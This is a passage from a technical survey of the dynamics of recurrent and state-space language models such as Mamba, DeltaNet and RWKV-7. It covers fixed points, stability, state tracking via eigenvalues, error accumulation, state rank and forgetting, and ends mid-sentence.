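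The same reasoning applies to each layer in turn, however many there are. Once a layer has settled, the layer above receives an almost constant input, and its update converges to a fixed affine map. If all eigenvalues of that map's transition matrix are below one in magnitude, the upper layer converges to the map's single fixed point. The reasoning also requires the gates, keys and values to depend continuously on their input, which they normally do.

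Mamba and Mamba-2 always meet the eigenvalue condition because all their decay factors are below one. A language model built only from such layers has exactly one fixed point for each token in its vocabulary, and every starting state leads to it. Stacking layers makes the network nonlinear but does not give it the eight separate memories of the three-bit network, which required feedback between units.

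### Neutral directions and eigenvalues of −1

The argument fails if a layer does not contract. A DeltaNet layer without a gate settles at a point that depends on the earlier text, because part of its state never changes. The layers above then receive different inputs after different texts and settle at different points. The network therefore has a continuous family of fixed points, which is generally curved because the upper layers respond nonlinearly.

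Such a network can appear to have discrete attractors. Let the lower layer hold its value forever, h_t = h_(t-1), and let the upper one read only the sign of h:

g_t = 0.5 g_(t-1) + sign(h_t)

The upper state g goes to 2 if the lower state h is positive and to −2 if h is negative, so recordings of g alone would suggest two stable memories. Although g returns after noise shifts it, h holds the memory and has no error correction, so enough small shifts of h in one direction will eventually flip g.

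The argument also fails when an eigenvalue is −1, which the delta rule reaches at β = 2. Let the lower layer be the one-number network with a = −1, whose state h alternates between 1 and 0. An upper layer with g_t = 0.5 g_(t-1) + h_t eventually alternates between 4/3 and 2/3, although its own eigenvalue is 0.5. So a repeated token does not guarantee the same gate at every step in the upper layers, and an analyst has to check the stability of those layers over the whole cycle.

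### Temporary growth

The off-diagonal block C does not affect the eigenvalues, but it can make differences grow for a while before they shrink. Suppose both layers have an eigenvalue of 0.9 and C = 1. A displacement of size 1 in the lower state then shrinks as 0.9^t, while its effect on the upper state is

t × 0.9^(t−1)

This reaches 3.87 after nine or ten tokens and stays above 1 until token 35. In a chain of four such layers, the effect on the top layer peaks at about 236 times the original displacement, after 29 or 30 tokens, even though all the eigenvalues are still 0.9. A real stack also has residual connections that carry each layer's output directly to the layers above, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

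The size of C depends on what the upper layer has stored. For one-number layers with gate a(h) and write w(h), the derivative of g_t with respect to h_t is

a′(h_t) g_(t-1) + w′(h_t)

where a prime marks a derivative. The first term is proportional to the old upper state. A small change in a gate therefore matters more when the layer it controls holds a large state. Over a few dozen tokens, eigenvalues alone are a poor guide to how strongly a deep network reacts to a disturbance.

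### Forgetting under real text

When the token changes at every step, contraction has a different consequence. Take two copies of the network that read the same text from different starting states. In the lowest layer, their difference shrinks at every token. In the next layer, with h′ and g′ for the second copy,

g_t − g′_t = a(h_t) (g_(t-1) − g′_(t-1)) + (a(h_t) − a(h′_t)) g′_(t-1) + w(h_t) − w(h′_t)

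If g′ stays bounded, every term after the first vanishes as h′ approaches h, so the difference in the upper layer also shrinks. We can repeat this argument for each layer to show that the whole stack eventually stops depending on its starting state and follows a single path determined by the text. This is the echo state property of Ceni and colleagues.

Every sequence of transition matrices that the text produces has to contract. Checking each matrix separately is not enough, as the growing states of Gated DeltaNet-2 showed. *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* proves that Mamba's recurrence keeps its state bounded for bounded input. Mamba's decay factors are plain numbers below one, so their product is below one in any order.

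Zubić and Scaramuzza (2026), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, prove forgetting for a wider class of continuous-time layers by assigning an energy to the state. The energy must lie between two positive multiples of the squared size of the state, the larger of which is c. If, without driving input, the energy falls at a rate of at least β times the squared size, then it decays at least as fast as e^(−βt/c). This holds for every gate schedule, including those that jump from one token to the next.

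Zubić and Scaramuzza also trained time-series forecasters that contain Mamba, adding a penalty for violations of a related condition. Violations fell by about 92 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy, but the more stable state did not make forecasts more accurate on corrupted inputs. The condition covers only Mamba's recurrence, and they offer no certificate for a full network with normalisation and residual connections.

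Stability has a proven benefit for learning in simpler stacks, where the layers' coefficients do not depend on the input. *Length Independent Generalization Bounds for Deep SSM Architectures* bounds the gap between error on training data and error on new data for such stacks when their layers are stable. The bound does not grow with sequence length, and it tightens as the layers become more stable.

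We can infer little about a head's useful memory from a guarantee that it will eventually forget. For example, a head with a gate of 0.9999 loses less than a fifth of its content over a 2,000-token text.

### A set of states instead of a list of fixed points

If each text determines its own path, a list of fixed points describes only texts that repeat a single token. A network with one number and two possible tokens, 0 and 1, shows how much the list leaves out:

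h_t = 0.3 h_(t-1) + x_t

The two fixed points are 0 and 1.43. On a long mixed text, the state is between 0 and 0.43 whenever the latest token is 0, and between 1 and 1.43 whenever it is 1. The token before that splits each range in two. After a 1, for example, the state is between 1.3 and 1.43 if the previous token was also 1, and between 1 and 1.13 if it was 0. Each earlier token splits the ranges further, without end, so each possible past has its own point, and texts with the same recent tokens have nearby points.

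The two fixed points are the extremes of this set. Under an alternating text, the state moves between 0.33 and 1.10 and never comes close to either. In a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a complete list of 100,000 fixed points would omit nearly every state that occurs in practice. The analysis should instead examine the set of states that real texts produce and the Lyapunov exponents along each path.

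### Lyapunov exponents of Mamba

Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, prove that the largest Lyapunov exponent of a Mamba or Mamba-2 layer is never positive. The transition matrices are diagonal, so their product over many tokens is a product of ordinary numbers in each dimension. For the slowest dimension i, the exponent is

λ_max = A_i × (long-run average of Δ_i)

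A_i is at most zero and Δ_i is never negative, so λ_max ≤ 0. This bound holds whatever weights training produces, because of how the software stores A.

A practical concern about numerical precision motivated the theorem. The Mamba models had been pretrained with 32-bit numbers, and according to official guidance, fine-tuning them with 16-bit numbers might be unstable. Halloran and colleagues compared Mamba with similarly sized transformers from two open families, Pythia and OpenELM, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They measured how much accuracy changed when the computation used a 16-bit format (FP16 or BF16) instead of full precision. Pythia was the closest match because it shared Mamba's pretraining data.

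| Average change in MMLU accuracy (percentage points) | Mamba | Pythia | OpenELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the pretrained model, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | – |
| Running the pretrained model, BF16 | 0.48 | 0.41 | – |
| After fine-tuning, FP16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| After fine-tuning, BF16 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The fine-tuning rows cover models of up to about a billion parameters trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. The 16-bit runs updated small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters), while the full-precision runs updated all the weights. Mamba changed least in both formats. Without fine-tuning, Mamba and Pythia were about equally sensitive.

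In the published version, Halloran and colleagues (2025) attribute Mamba's robustness to its provably stable recurrence. The experiments are consistent with that explanation but do not rule out others. Pythia is a transformer and has no recurrent state in which rounding errors could compound, so the stability of Mamba's recurrence cannot explain why Mamba did better than Pythia. Test accuracy is also an indirect measure of stability, because a state can change considerably without changing which answer scores highest.

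The theorem covers only part of the network's dynamics. Its proof multiplies the derivatives of each state with respect to the previous one and holds the gates fixed, and Zubić and Scaramuzza describe it as treating the recurrence as a fixed system for each input. In a single layer, this omission matters little. A disturbed input changes the gate and the write once (or a few times, with the short convolution), and the resulting difference then decays. In a stack, a disturbed state in layer 1 alters the input to layer 2 at every later token, through the block C that the proof leaves out. The block-triangular argument partly addresses this omission. If every layer contracts at some minimum rate and C stays bounded, differences in the whole network also eventually die out, though they may first grow temporarily, as described above.

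Rounding is harder to cover because it introduces a new error at every token. With a gate of α, errors of size ε can accumulate to ε/(1 − α), just as constant writes do. With α = 1, the total error can grow in proportion to the number of tokens, even though the exponent is zero. The robustness bounds in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* also grow linearly with sequence length. Fine-tuning raises a separate problem because it changes the map itself. The original and fine-tuned maps can both be stable and still lead to different states on the same text.

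### Generated text closes the loop

All the results so far assume the text is given. When a model reads its own output, the top layer influences the bottom one through the chosen token, so the argument that layers settle in order no longer holds.

A contracting layer can then have several attractors. Let h_t = 0.5 h_(t-1) + x_t, and let the program choose the token so that x_t = 1 if h_(t-1) is at least 1, and x_t = 0 otherwise. The state converges to 2 from a start of 1.2 and to 0 from a start of 0.8. Reversing the rule gives a cycle between 4/3 and 2/3. If the text were given instead, the effect of the starting state would halve at every token. Choosing a token rounds the graded state to a discrete symbol, which pushes the state back toward one of the attractors. Writing tokens can therefore provide the error correction that the recurrent layers lack.

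This suggests a way to find attractors in a recurrent language model that always picks the most probable token. An analyst can feed the model a candidate phrase repeatedly until its states settle into a cycle, then check whether each next token of the phrase is the one the model ranks as most probable. If it is, by a clear margin at every position, a small change in the state does not change the text, and the states return to the cycle provided that the layers contract over one pass through the phrase. Each phrase that passes this test gives a separate attractor, except that phrases differing only in their starting point give the same one.

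A fixed-size state stored with finite precision can take only finitely many values, so text generated in this way must eventually repeat exactly. The number of possible states is so large that this may never matter in practice. This guarantee does not hold for a transformer with a growing cache.

Once its context is capped, a softmax transformer that reads its own output is also a fixed-size dynamical system. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) studies such loops in transformers trained on simple equations, including one with 8,304 parameters. Its training data came from the logistic map,

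x_(t+1) = r x_t (1 − x_t)

with r between 2 and 3, where every typical trajectory settles at a fixed point. The model learned to predict one step ahead, given r and the earlier values. The researchers then fed its predictions back in and raised r as high as 4. The model's own dynamics went from a fixed point to a cycle of two values, then four, and so on up to 128, with chaos at higher r. The intervals of r between successive doublings shrank by a factor of 4.6687, against a theoretical limit of about 4.6692. When the researchers broke the link between r and the trajectories in the training data, the doublings disappeared.

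With a context of one value, the loop maps one number to one number, so the classical tools apply. The product of the map's derivatives around a cycle is its multiplier. The cycle is stable if the multiplier has magnitude below one, and its period doubles when the multiplier passes through −1. For a cycle of p values, the Lyapunov exponent is the logarithm of the multiplier's magnitude divided by p. For example, the logistic map at r = 3.2 alternates between 0.513 and 0.800, with a multiplier of 0.16 and a Lyapunov exponent of −0.92. With a context of C values, the state is the window of the last C outputs, and the eigenvalues of a C × C matrix replace the multiplier.

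The result shows that a softmax transformer can have fixed points, cycles and chaos when it runs on its own output, and that good one-step predictions on settled data do not rule out chaos elsewhere. These outputs are continuous numbers, however. In a language model, a small change can change which token is chosen, and the derivative around the loop would not capture that jump.

### Attraction to the first token across depth

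Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, also find attractors in Mamba, but "time" in their analysis means depth. They follow the vector at each token position as it moves up through the layers. To treat depth as continuous, they replace the stack of separate layers with a differential equation. Normalisation keeps each vector x_l at length one, so it moves on a sphere:

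dx_l/dt = P_l (sum over j ≤ l of M_(lj) x_j)

Here l is the token position and t is the depth. Writing out the recurrence as a sum over earlier tokens gives M_(lj), the weight of token j in the layer's output at token l. P_l removes the sum's component along x_l. The recurrent state does not appear in the equation, so a fixed point here is an arrangement of token vectors that further layers would leave unchanged.

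Their main theorem assumes that all channels share one decay rate and one step-size function, and that the weights are the same at every depth. It also assumes that the matrix used to compare tokens (the product of Mamba's output and input projections) is symmetric and gives the first token a positive score with itself. Under these conditions, the first token stays fixed because it receives input only from itself. For almost every starting arrangement, all the other tokens converge exponentially to the first token's vector or its negative.

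Two tokens on a circle show why. Let φ be the angle between them, and let the comparison matrix be the identity. The pull on the second token is proportional to cos φ, and the part of that pull that can turn it is proportional to sin φ, so

dφ/dt = −c cos φ sin φ

with c positive. An angle below 90 degrees shrinks to zero, and an angle above 90 degrees grows to 180. Only a token at exactly 90 degrees stays where it is, and any disturbance sends it one way or the other. The third token then receives input from two vectors that already lie on one line, and so on through the text. A further theorem lets the weights vary with depth, as long as they converge exponentially to fixed values and the limiting comparison matrix is positive definite.

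If the channels have different step sizes, the first token moves too. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for one special choice of weights, it converges to the coordinate axis on which it had its largest entry. They also passed 64 sequences through a stack of simplified Mamba-2 blocks that shared weights and had no convolutions, input projections or output projections. Most of the first tokens ended up with all but one entry close to zero.

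They tested a trained language model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, by writing out its recurrence as attention-like weights. They sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer and counted those in which the first token's score exceeded 0.3. The share of such channels increased with depth, and in the last layers the first token outweighed nearly all the others. Transformers show a similar concentration, known as an attention sink.

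This agrees with the theory's prediction that the first token is special, but it does not test the convergence theorem. The theorem concerns the directions of the token vectors, whereas the test measured how much tokens contribute to one another. Falcon-Mamba-7B also has different weights in every layer, a finite number of layers, and the convolutions and projections that the idealised system leaves out. If its token vectors did converge completely, the last layer would contain only the first token's direction and its opposite. The model could then make at most two predictions across all texts that begin with that token, so a working language model has to stay well short of the theorem's limit.

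## Eigenvalues and the tracking of discrete states

The three-bit memory network kept each combination of bits in its own attractor. A linear recurrent layer has no isolated attractors, so it must store a discrete variable another way. Whether it can do so depends largely on the eigenvalues of its transition matrices.

State tracking means keeping a variable up to date as a text changes it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a light switch as a simple example. Each token either flips the switch (1) or does nothing (0), and the model has to output whether the light is on. The answer is the parity of the string, meaning whether it contains an odd or even number of ones.

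A state of one number can track parity if it starts at 1, changes sign at every 1 and stays the same at every 0. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1:

| Token | start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by | – | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| State | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The state ends at −1 because the string contains three ones, an odd number. The layer writes nothing to the state after the start, so the tokens affect it only through the transition.

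A layer could instead count the ones and use the readout to determine whether the total is odd. Grazzi and colleagues object that the total eventually exceeds the range of the number format, and that the readout would have to learn a function that alternates between two values indefinitely.

### Permutations and fixed depth

Token order does not matter for parity, but it does when people swap objects. If Alice trades coins with Bob and then Bob trades with Carl, the coins end up in different places than if Bob and Carl trade first. Merrill and colleagues show that tracking five objects under arbitrary rearrangements is already among the hardest state-tracking problems. Following chess moves written as pairs of squares is at least as hard, as is following a program that swaps entries in a list.

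They prove that S4 and Mamba with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this problem for texts of every length. The proof assumes TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a widely held conjecture in complexity theory that circuits of fixed depth cannot do certain step-by-step computations. Transformers have the same limitation.

The argument starts from the sum form of the recurrence, in which each write is multiplied by all the later transition matrices. In Mamba these matrices are diagonal, so multiplying them only requires multiplying numbers, which a circuit of fixed depth can do. S4 uses the same matrix at every token, so the product is a power of that matrix, which such a circuit can also compute. Neither simplification applies to full matrices that change with the input. When Merrill and colleagues gave S4 such matrices, a single layer learned the task.

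Their experiments used three sets of 60 operations each: addition modulo 60, the even permutations of five objects, and a set of intermediate difficulty in which order also matters. For each text length, they found the fewest layers needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy. One layer of a classical recurrent network was enough at every length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer texts on both tasks where order matters, although S4 and Mamba never needed more than the transformer.

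Parity is easy enough for a circuit of fixed depth, so this theorem does not explain why Mamba fails at it.

### Why positive eigenvalues are not enough

Grazzi and colleagues prove that a network with finite precision and a fixed number of layers can solve parity at every length only if some transition matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue. The transition matrices of Mamba, Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention have neither in their standard forms.

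The proof uses an input of only ones, for which the correct answer alternates forever. If all eigenvalues are real and non-negative, the fastest-growing terms in each entry of the lowest layer's state eventually outweigh the others. Each entry then moves in only one direction, so the rounded state eventually stops changing. The next layer then receives a constant input, and its state stops changing too. This repeats up to the top layer, which then gives the same answer for odd and even counts.

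Negative eigenvalues let a network compute parity but not count modulo three. With real eigenvalues of either sign, the rounded state of the lowest layer eventually alternates between at most two values. The next layer then receives a cycle of two inputs and can repeat every four tokens, the one above it every eight, and so on. No layer reaches a period of three unless a transition matrix, or a product of several, has a complex eigenvalue. Real triangular matrices, including diagonal ones, cannot meet this condition because their products are also triangular, and the eigenvalues of a real triangular matrix are the real numbers on its diagonal.

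The delta rule's matrices, I − β k k^T, are not triangular in general. Grazzi and colleagues double the range of β, from 0–1 to 0–2, which widens the range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. At β = 2 the matrix is a reflection. With the key (1, −1)/√2, for instance, it exchanges the two entries of a column:

I − 2 k k^T = [ 0, 1 ; 1, 0 ]

Swapping two objects is a reflection, and any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps, so a product of at most four reflections can represent it. Two reflections across mirrors at an angle θ make a rotation by 2θ, so mirrors 60 degrees apart rotate the state by 120 degrees. Three of these rotations return the state to its starting point, which lets a model count modulo three.

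More generally, networks whose transition matrices are products of these factors can recognise any regular language, meaning any language that a finite-state machine can recognise. The number of layers in the construction may grow exponentially with the number of machine states, and training is not guaranteed to find the solution.

Grazzi and colleagues trained small models on strings of up to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of 40 to 256 tokens. The table shows the best score from three runs, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The sLSTM is a recurrent layer with a nonlinear update.

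| Model | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 2.2 | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| sLSTM | – | 100 | 78.7 | 17.8 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 100 | 24.1 | 11.6 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 1.7 | 31.4 | 19.4 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 100 | 97.1 | 26.0 |

The wider range was enough for both models to solve parity. It helped DeltaNet far more than Mamba on arithmetic, as the theory predicts, because Mamba's matrices remain diagonal. Language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters also trained stably with the wider range. Their overall prediction error stayed about the same, but DeltaNet improved on code and mathematics.

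### Several reflections per token

A single DeltaNet layer applies one reflection per token, which can swap two items but can't rearrange several arbitrarily. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) applies several delta-rule updates per token, each with its own key, value and step size. The transition matrix is then a product of one factor per update, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of updates.

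They trained single layers on sequences of 128 permutations and tested them on up to 512. Permutations of three objects needed two factors and permutations of five needed four, in line with the theory. Permutations of four objects should have needed three but needed only two, because the 24 permutations of four objects correspond to the 24 rotations of a cube, and two reflections can produce any rotation in three dimensions.

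Siems and colleagues checked whether the trained layer used this shortcut. In one head, both step sizes were close to 2 for all 24 permutations, so both factors were reflections. Three directions accounted for over 95 per cent of the variance in that head's keys. This is a rare case in which a trained layer's algorithm could be read from its transition matrices, without a search for fixed points.

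Adding layers helped less than adding factors. Two DeltaNet layers can in theory handle permutations of three objects, but trained two-layer models did poorly, and three layers were needed. With eigenvalues restricted to the range from 0 to 1, DeltaProduct failed to learn the task even at the training length, regardless of the number of factors.

### RWKV-7 and Mamba-3

Peng and colleagues prove that one RWKV-7 layer can track swaps of five objects and that four layers can recognise any regular language. Both proofs double the subtracted term in the transition matrix so that an eigenvalue can reach −1. In the released language models, the lower limit is about −0.45, and a state that flips sign ten times at that limit shrinks to 0.03 per cent of its original size. When the layer-counting experiment of Merrill and colleagues was repeated with a threshold of 95 per cent, RWKV-7 did better than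 transformers, S4 and Mamba but slightly worse than a classical recurrent network.

Mamba-3 tracks parity by rotating a pair of state dimensions by 180 degrees each time it reads a 1. Lahoti and colleagues tested it on the three tasks that Grazzi and colleagues used. It scored 100 on parity, 98.5 on modular arithmetic and 87.8 on arithmetic with brackets. Without rotations, it scored below 3 on all three. With rotation angles that did not depend on the token, it scored 1.6 on parity. Gated DeltaNet with the wider eigenvalue range also scored 100 on parity and did slightly better than Mamba-3 on the other two tasks, with 99.3 and 93.5.

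Mamba-3's rotations always turn the same pairs of dimensions, so their product is the same in any order. A single layer can use them to count, but its transitions cannot represent rearrangements whose order matters.

### Storage without error correction

All these constructions assume that the state is exact. In practice, rounding and imperfectly learned weights add small errors. Suppose the parity state should be s, either 1 or −1, but is actually s + e. The next 1 in the text gives

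−(s + e) = −s − e

so the sign of the stored bit is right and the error is as large as before. If the eigenvalue is −a, with a below one, the error shrinks to ae but the signal also shrinks to a. The ratio between them stays the same, while every new error arrives at full size.

Suppose each token adds an error of at most 0.001. With a = 1, the errors can reverse the sign of the state after about 1,000 tokens if they all push it in the same direction. If they are independent and random, this typically takes about a million tokens. With a = 0.99, the accumulated error stays below 0.1, but a sequence of ones reduces the signal to that size after about 230 tokens.

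No choice of write can fix this. Two ones in a row must return each stored value to itself, so both values are fixed points of the same affine map. Every state on the line through them is then also a fixed point, so the update does not correct errors along that line. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove the general case: for any number of stored states and any sequence of tokens that should leave them all unchanged, the layer cannot correct errors along the directions that separate those states.

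A nonlinear network has no such restriction. For example, it can track parity by updating its state h to tanh(2h) when it reads a 0 and to −tanh(2h) when it reads a 1. The state is then near 0.96 or −0.96, and its sign represents the parity. If an error moves the state 0.1 toward zero, the tanh reduces that error to 0.02 after one token and to less than 0.004 after two.

Chung and colleagues derive an approximate limit of M/(2d) tokens on the length of text over which a linear layer can track states. Here M is the distance between the closest stored states at the readout, and d is the steady amount by which errors shift the state per token. Halving the drift therefore doubles the usable length.

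### Tests on longer sequences

Chung and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 60 tokens and measured the longest sequence, up to 1,000 tokens, on which accuracy stayed at or above 90 per cent. The table gives results for one and two layers, using the best configuration for each. A dash means the model did not learn the training task.

| Model | Parity | Counting modulo six | Permutations of three objects |
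|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba with negative eigenvalues | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Plain tanh network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

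The old tanh network passed every test. Most of the linear models worked up to several times the training length and then failed, as expected with neutral storage. Parity was the exception, perhaps partly because its solution lies at the edge of the permitted range. A step size that saturates near 2 gives an eigenvalue very close to −1, whereas counting modulo six needs an eigenvalue at a particular angle. One two-layer linear network with dense, input-dependent matrices also reached 1,000 tokens on permutations, so a linear update does not always fail within that length.

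Chung and colleagues also added noise to the state at token 20 of the permutation task and compared the result with an undisturbed run. In the tanh network, the noise died out while the stored information survived. In Mamba, Mamba-3 and Mamba with negative eigenvalues, the noise faded only along with the rest of the state, and in the dense linear network it grew.

Some of the errors come from training. Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, studied a layer that multiplies a state vector by exact reflections and then adds a learned write, which the tasks do not require. Trained on 32-token sequences, the layer tracked permutations of five objects perfectly at that length, but its median accuracy at token 512 was 20 per cent. When the same layer was trained without the write, the median was 100 per cent.

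The failing models had usually also learned the correct reflections. Howe took models trained on parity and three permutation tasks, each with the smallest sufficient number of reflections, and set the write to zero. Without further training, 18 of 20 then stayed accurate up to token 512. In another test, training began from a hand-built exact solution with no write. The write grew during training, and accuracy on permutations of five objects fell to 23 per cent. Howe suggests that reflections cannot enlarge the state, so training can make the predictions more confident only through the write.

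This fits the theorem of Chung and colleagues, since a linear layer can stay accurate for a long time if almost nothing disturbs its state. But deleting the write is not an option in a language model, because the write carries the content of the text. Deleting it also did not fix counting modulo three, where median accuracy at token 512 was 34 per cent, about the same as guessing. Howe found a steady drift in the rotation. If each token turns the state 0.2 degrees too far, the error reaches 60 degrees after 300 tokens, halfway to the next of the three positions, and nothing in the update corrects it.

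A model can also succeed at the training length without having learned a general method. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers, and to a lesser extent Mamba, learned largely separate solutions for each sequence length when composing permutations of five objects.

Tasks closer to programming add uncertainty about the state. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) trained models on records of Python sessions that occasionally reveal the value of a variable. DeltaNet with the wider eigenvalue range learned to track the variables, while transformers failed even with frequent reveals. When the program's steps are random or only partly visible, the model has to keep a probability for each possible state. Each observation multiplies a state's probability by how likely the observation was in that state, and the results must then be rescaled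 to sum to one. A linear update cannot rescale them, so if every observation halves the total, about 10^(−30) of it remains after 100 observations, and the state eventually becomes too small for the number format to represent.

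## Memory, saturation and slow directions in trained models

A layer's update rule limits what it can store, but training determines how much of the state the layer fills and how long the contents last. Rank is one measure of how much the state holds. Any matrix is a sum of outer products of perpendicular unit vectors, each product multiplied by a positive weight called a singular value. The rank is the number of terms in this sum, so a state of rank 3 holds only three separate key-value directions, however many tokens went into it.

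### Two groups of heads in Qwen3-Next

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, measured the effective rank of the recurrent states in Qwen3-Next, a hybrid language model whose recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet. They defined effective rank as the number of singular values above one ten-thousandth of the largest, to exclude rounding noise. Each state is a 128 × 128 matrix that starts at zero, and each token adds at most one outer product, so the rank after t tokens is at most min(t, 128).

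In about half of the heads, the high-rank ones, the effective rank rose toward this limit and levelled off, while in the low-rank heads it stayed near zero. The same heads had high rank on encyclopedia articles, program code and mathematical papers. In most layers, the orderings of heads by rank at distant positions in a text had a correlation above 0.90.

Sun and colleagues then removed each group and tested two versions of the model on mathematics (MATH-500 and GSM8K) and on finding one fact in a long text:

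| Version | Heads removed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Finding a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | none | 75.0 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| Instruct | high-rank | 68.8 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| Instruct | low-rank | 25.0 | 75.0 | 46.9 |
| Thinking | none | 78.1 | 96.9 | 90.6 |
| Thinking | high-rank | 65.6 | 90.6 | 62.5 |
| Thinking | low-rank | 25.0 | 75.0 | 43.8 |

The low-rank heads mattered more in every test. Removing the heads with the highest combined score for rank and size saved 38.9 per cent of the memory for these states. The researchers call the high-rank heads redundant, but the Thinking version lost 28 points on retrieval without them. All the scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions. If so, the Instruct version's fall from 93.8 to 90.6 represents one more wrong answer.

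Sun and colleagues suggest that high-rank heads store every token until the contents interfere, while low-rank heads select what matters. The gates could explain some of the low ranks more simply. If the keys are perpendicular and the writes equally large, a constant gate of 0.5 shrinks each write below the cutoff after 14 tokens, so the effective rank never exceeds 14. With a gate of 0.9, the limit is 88. Some low-rank heads may just forget quickly and process the latest few tokens. If so, removing them would damage almost any task. Comparing the gates of the two groups would help distinguish these explanations.

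### Whether the theory fits the gated delta rule

Sun and colleagues prove the rank limit for an additive update with a gate and for the delta rule without one. Qwen3-Next combines the two, but the proof extends easily, because the combined update is

S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + k_t (β_t v_t − α_t β_t S_(t-1)^T k_t)^T

which is the old state multiplied by a number, plus one outer product.

Their two theorems on stability over time do not apply to models with a gate or a delta rule, because both assume purely additive writes. In one theorem, the relative sizes of the heads' states settle down because the states keep growing, so each new token matters less. A gate stops that growth. With a gate of 0.99 and equal writes, each new token still contributes at least one per cent of the state. The theorem also compares only neighbouring tokens, whereas the measurements compared positions as far apart as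 tokens 128 and 2,048.

The proof of the other theorem, about rank, has a gap even for additive updates. According to the proof, once a token adds nothing to a head's rank, no later token can. But if a text repeats its first token and then continues with a new one, the rank can go 1, 1, 2. The stability of the two groups has therefore been observed in Qwen3-Next but not proved.

When Sun and colleagues fed the model a looping sequence of rare characters or common numbers, the effective rank oscillated in step with the loop and stayed well below its usual level. They interpret this as a failure to accumulate information. Fixed-point theory explains the result. In a gated layer whose input repeats every p tokens, old content decays and each new write uses one of at most p keys, so the state settles into a cycle of rank p or less.

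### A different measure of rank

*On State Reduction in Linear Attention* reports that trained linear-attention models generally have low-rank states. This seems to contradict the finding that half of Qwen3-Next's heads are nearly full, but the two papers define "effective rank" differently. Sun and colleagues count the singular values above a cutoff, while *On State Reduction* divides the sum of the squared singular values by the square of the largest. If one singular value is 1 and the other 127 are 0.01, all 128 pass the cutoff, but the second measure gives an effective rank of 1.01. A state can therefore be full by the first measure even when nearly all of its content lies in one direction.

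An uneven state is sensitive to errors in the query. If the strongest direction returns 100 times as much as the weakest, a query along the weakest direction produces a small output, and a small error along the strongest can overwhelm it. The paper proves that the worst-case amplification of a relative error is at least 1/√u, where u is the effective rank divided by its maximum. An effective rank of 1.28 out of 128 gives u = 0.01, so the worst-case amplification is at least tenfold. Trained models may rarely produce the queries that cause this.

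The researchers also shrank the states of trained models by deleting key channels and the matching query channels. In recurrent models of 370 million to 7 billion parameters and a hybrid of 9 billion, they could often remove about half of the channels with only a modest increase in perplexity. Rotating all keys and queries together leaves the outputs of a DeltaNet update unchanged, so pruning could in principle use better directions than the original channels. The short convolutions prevent this in practice because they filter each channel separately.

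The result reduces the state an analyst has to study by less than it may appear to. A 128 × 128 state without half of its key channels still has 8,192 entries.

### Learning to forget

A layer with a gate can forget, but it may not learn to do so in training. In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied Mamba-2 models pretrained on texts of 8,000 tokens. All but the smallest could retrieve a five-digit passkey almost perfectly from texts up to that length. Beyond 16,000 tokens they mostly failed, even when the passkey was recent. Decay cannot explain the loss of a recent item, so the researchers attributed the failures to interference from old content that the models had not erased.

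The gate values support this. In one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, three of the eight heads shown retained more than 99.7 per cent of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, the time constant is about 2.7 million tokens. These heads have a stable fixed point under constant input, as the theory requires, but no practical text is long enough for them to approach it.

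Chen and colleagues then forced the trained model to forget. In one method, they multiplied every gate by 0.9999, which limits the time constant to 10,000 tokens, and every write by 0.75. In another, they subtracted the decayed state from r tokens earlier:

S_t − (α_(t-r+1) ⋯ α_t) S_(t-r)

Because the update is linear, this leaves exactly the content of the last r tokens. Both methods reduced the errors on long texts, though the weaker writes worsened predictions on short texts.

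The researchers attribute the problem to states that are too large for the training texts. A model trained on texts of 512 tokens handled longer texts early in training and gradually lost this ability, while its recall within 512 tokens improved. To find out how much text a state needs, they trained models of several sizes on texts of different lengths. They counted a model as having learned to forget if its loss stayed below twice its maximum within the training length when it read a million tokens. The shortest sufficient training length was

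T_forget = 5.172 N − 4.469

where N is the number of entries in the state, apparently in millions, and T_forget is in thousands of tokens. For the 370-million-parameter model, whose state has about 12.6 million entries, this gives roughly 61,000 tokens. The longest text from which a model could retrieve a passkey grew much faster, as

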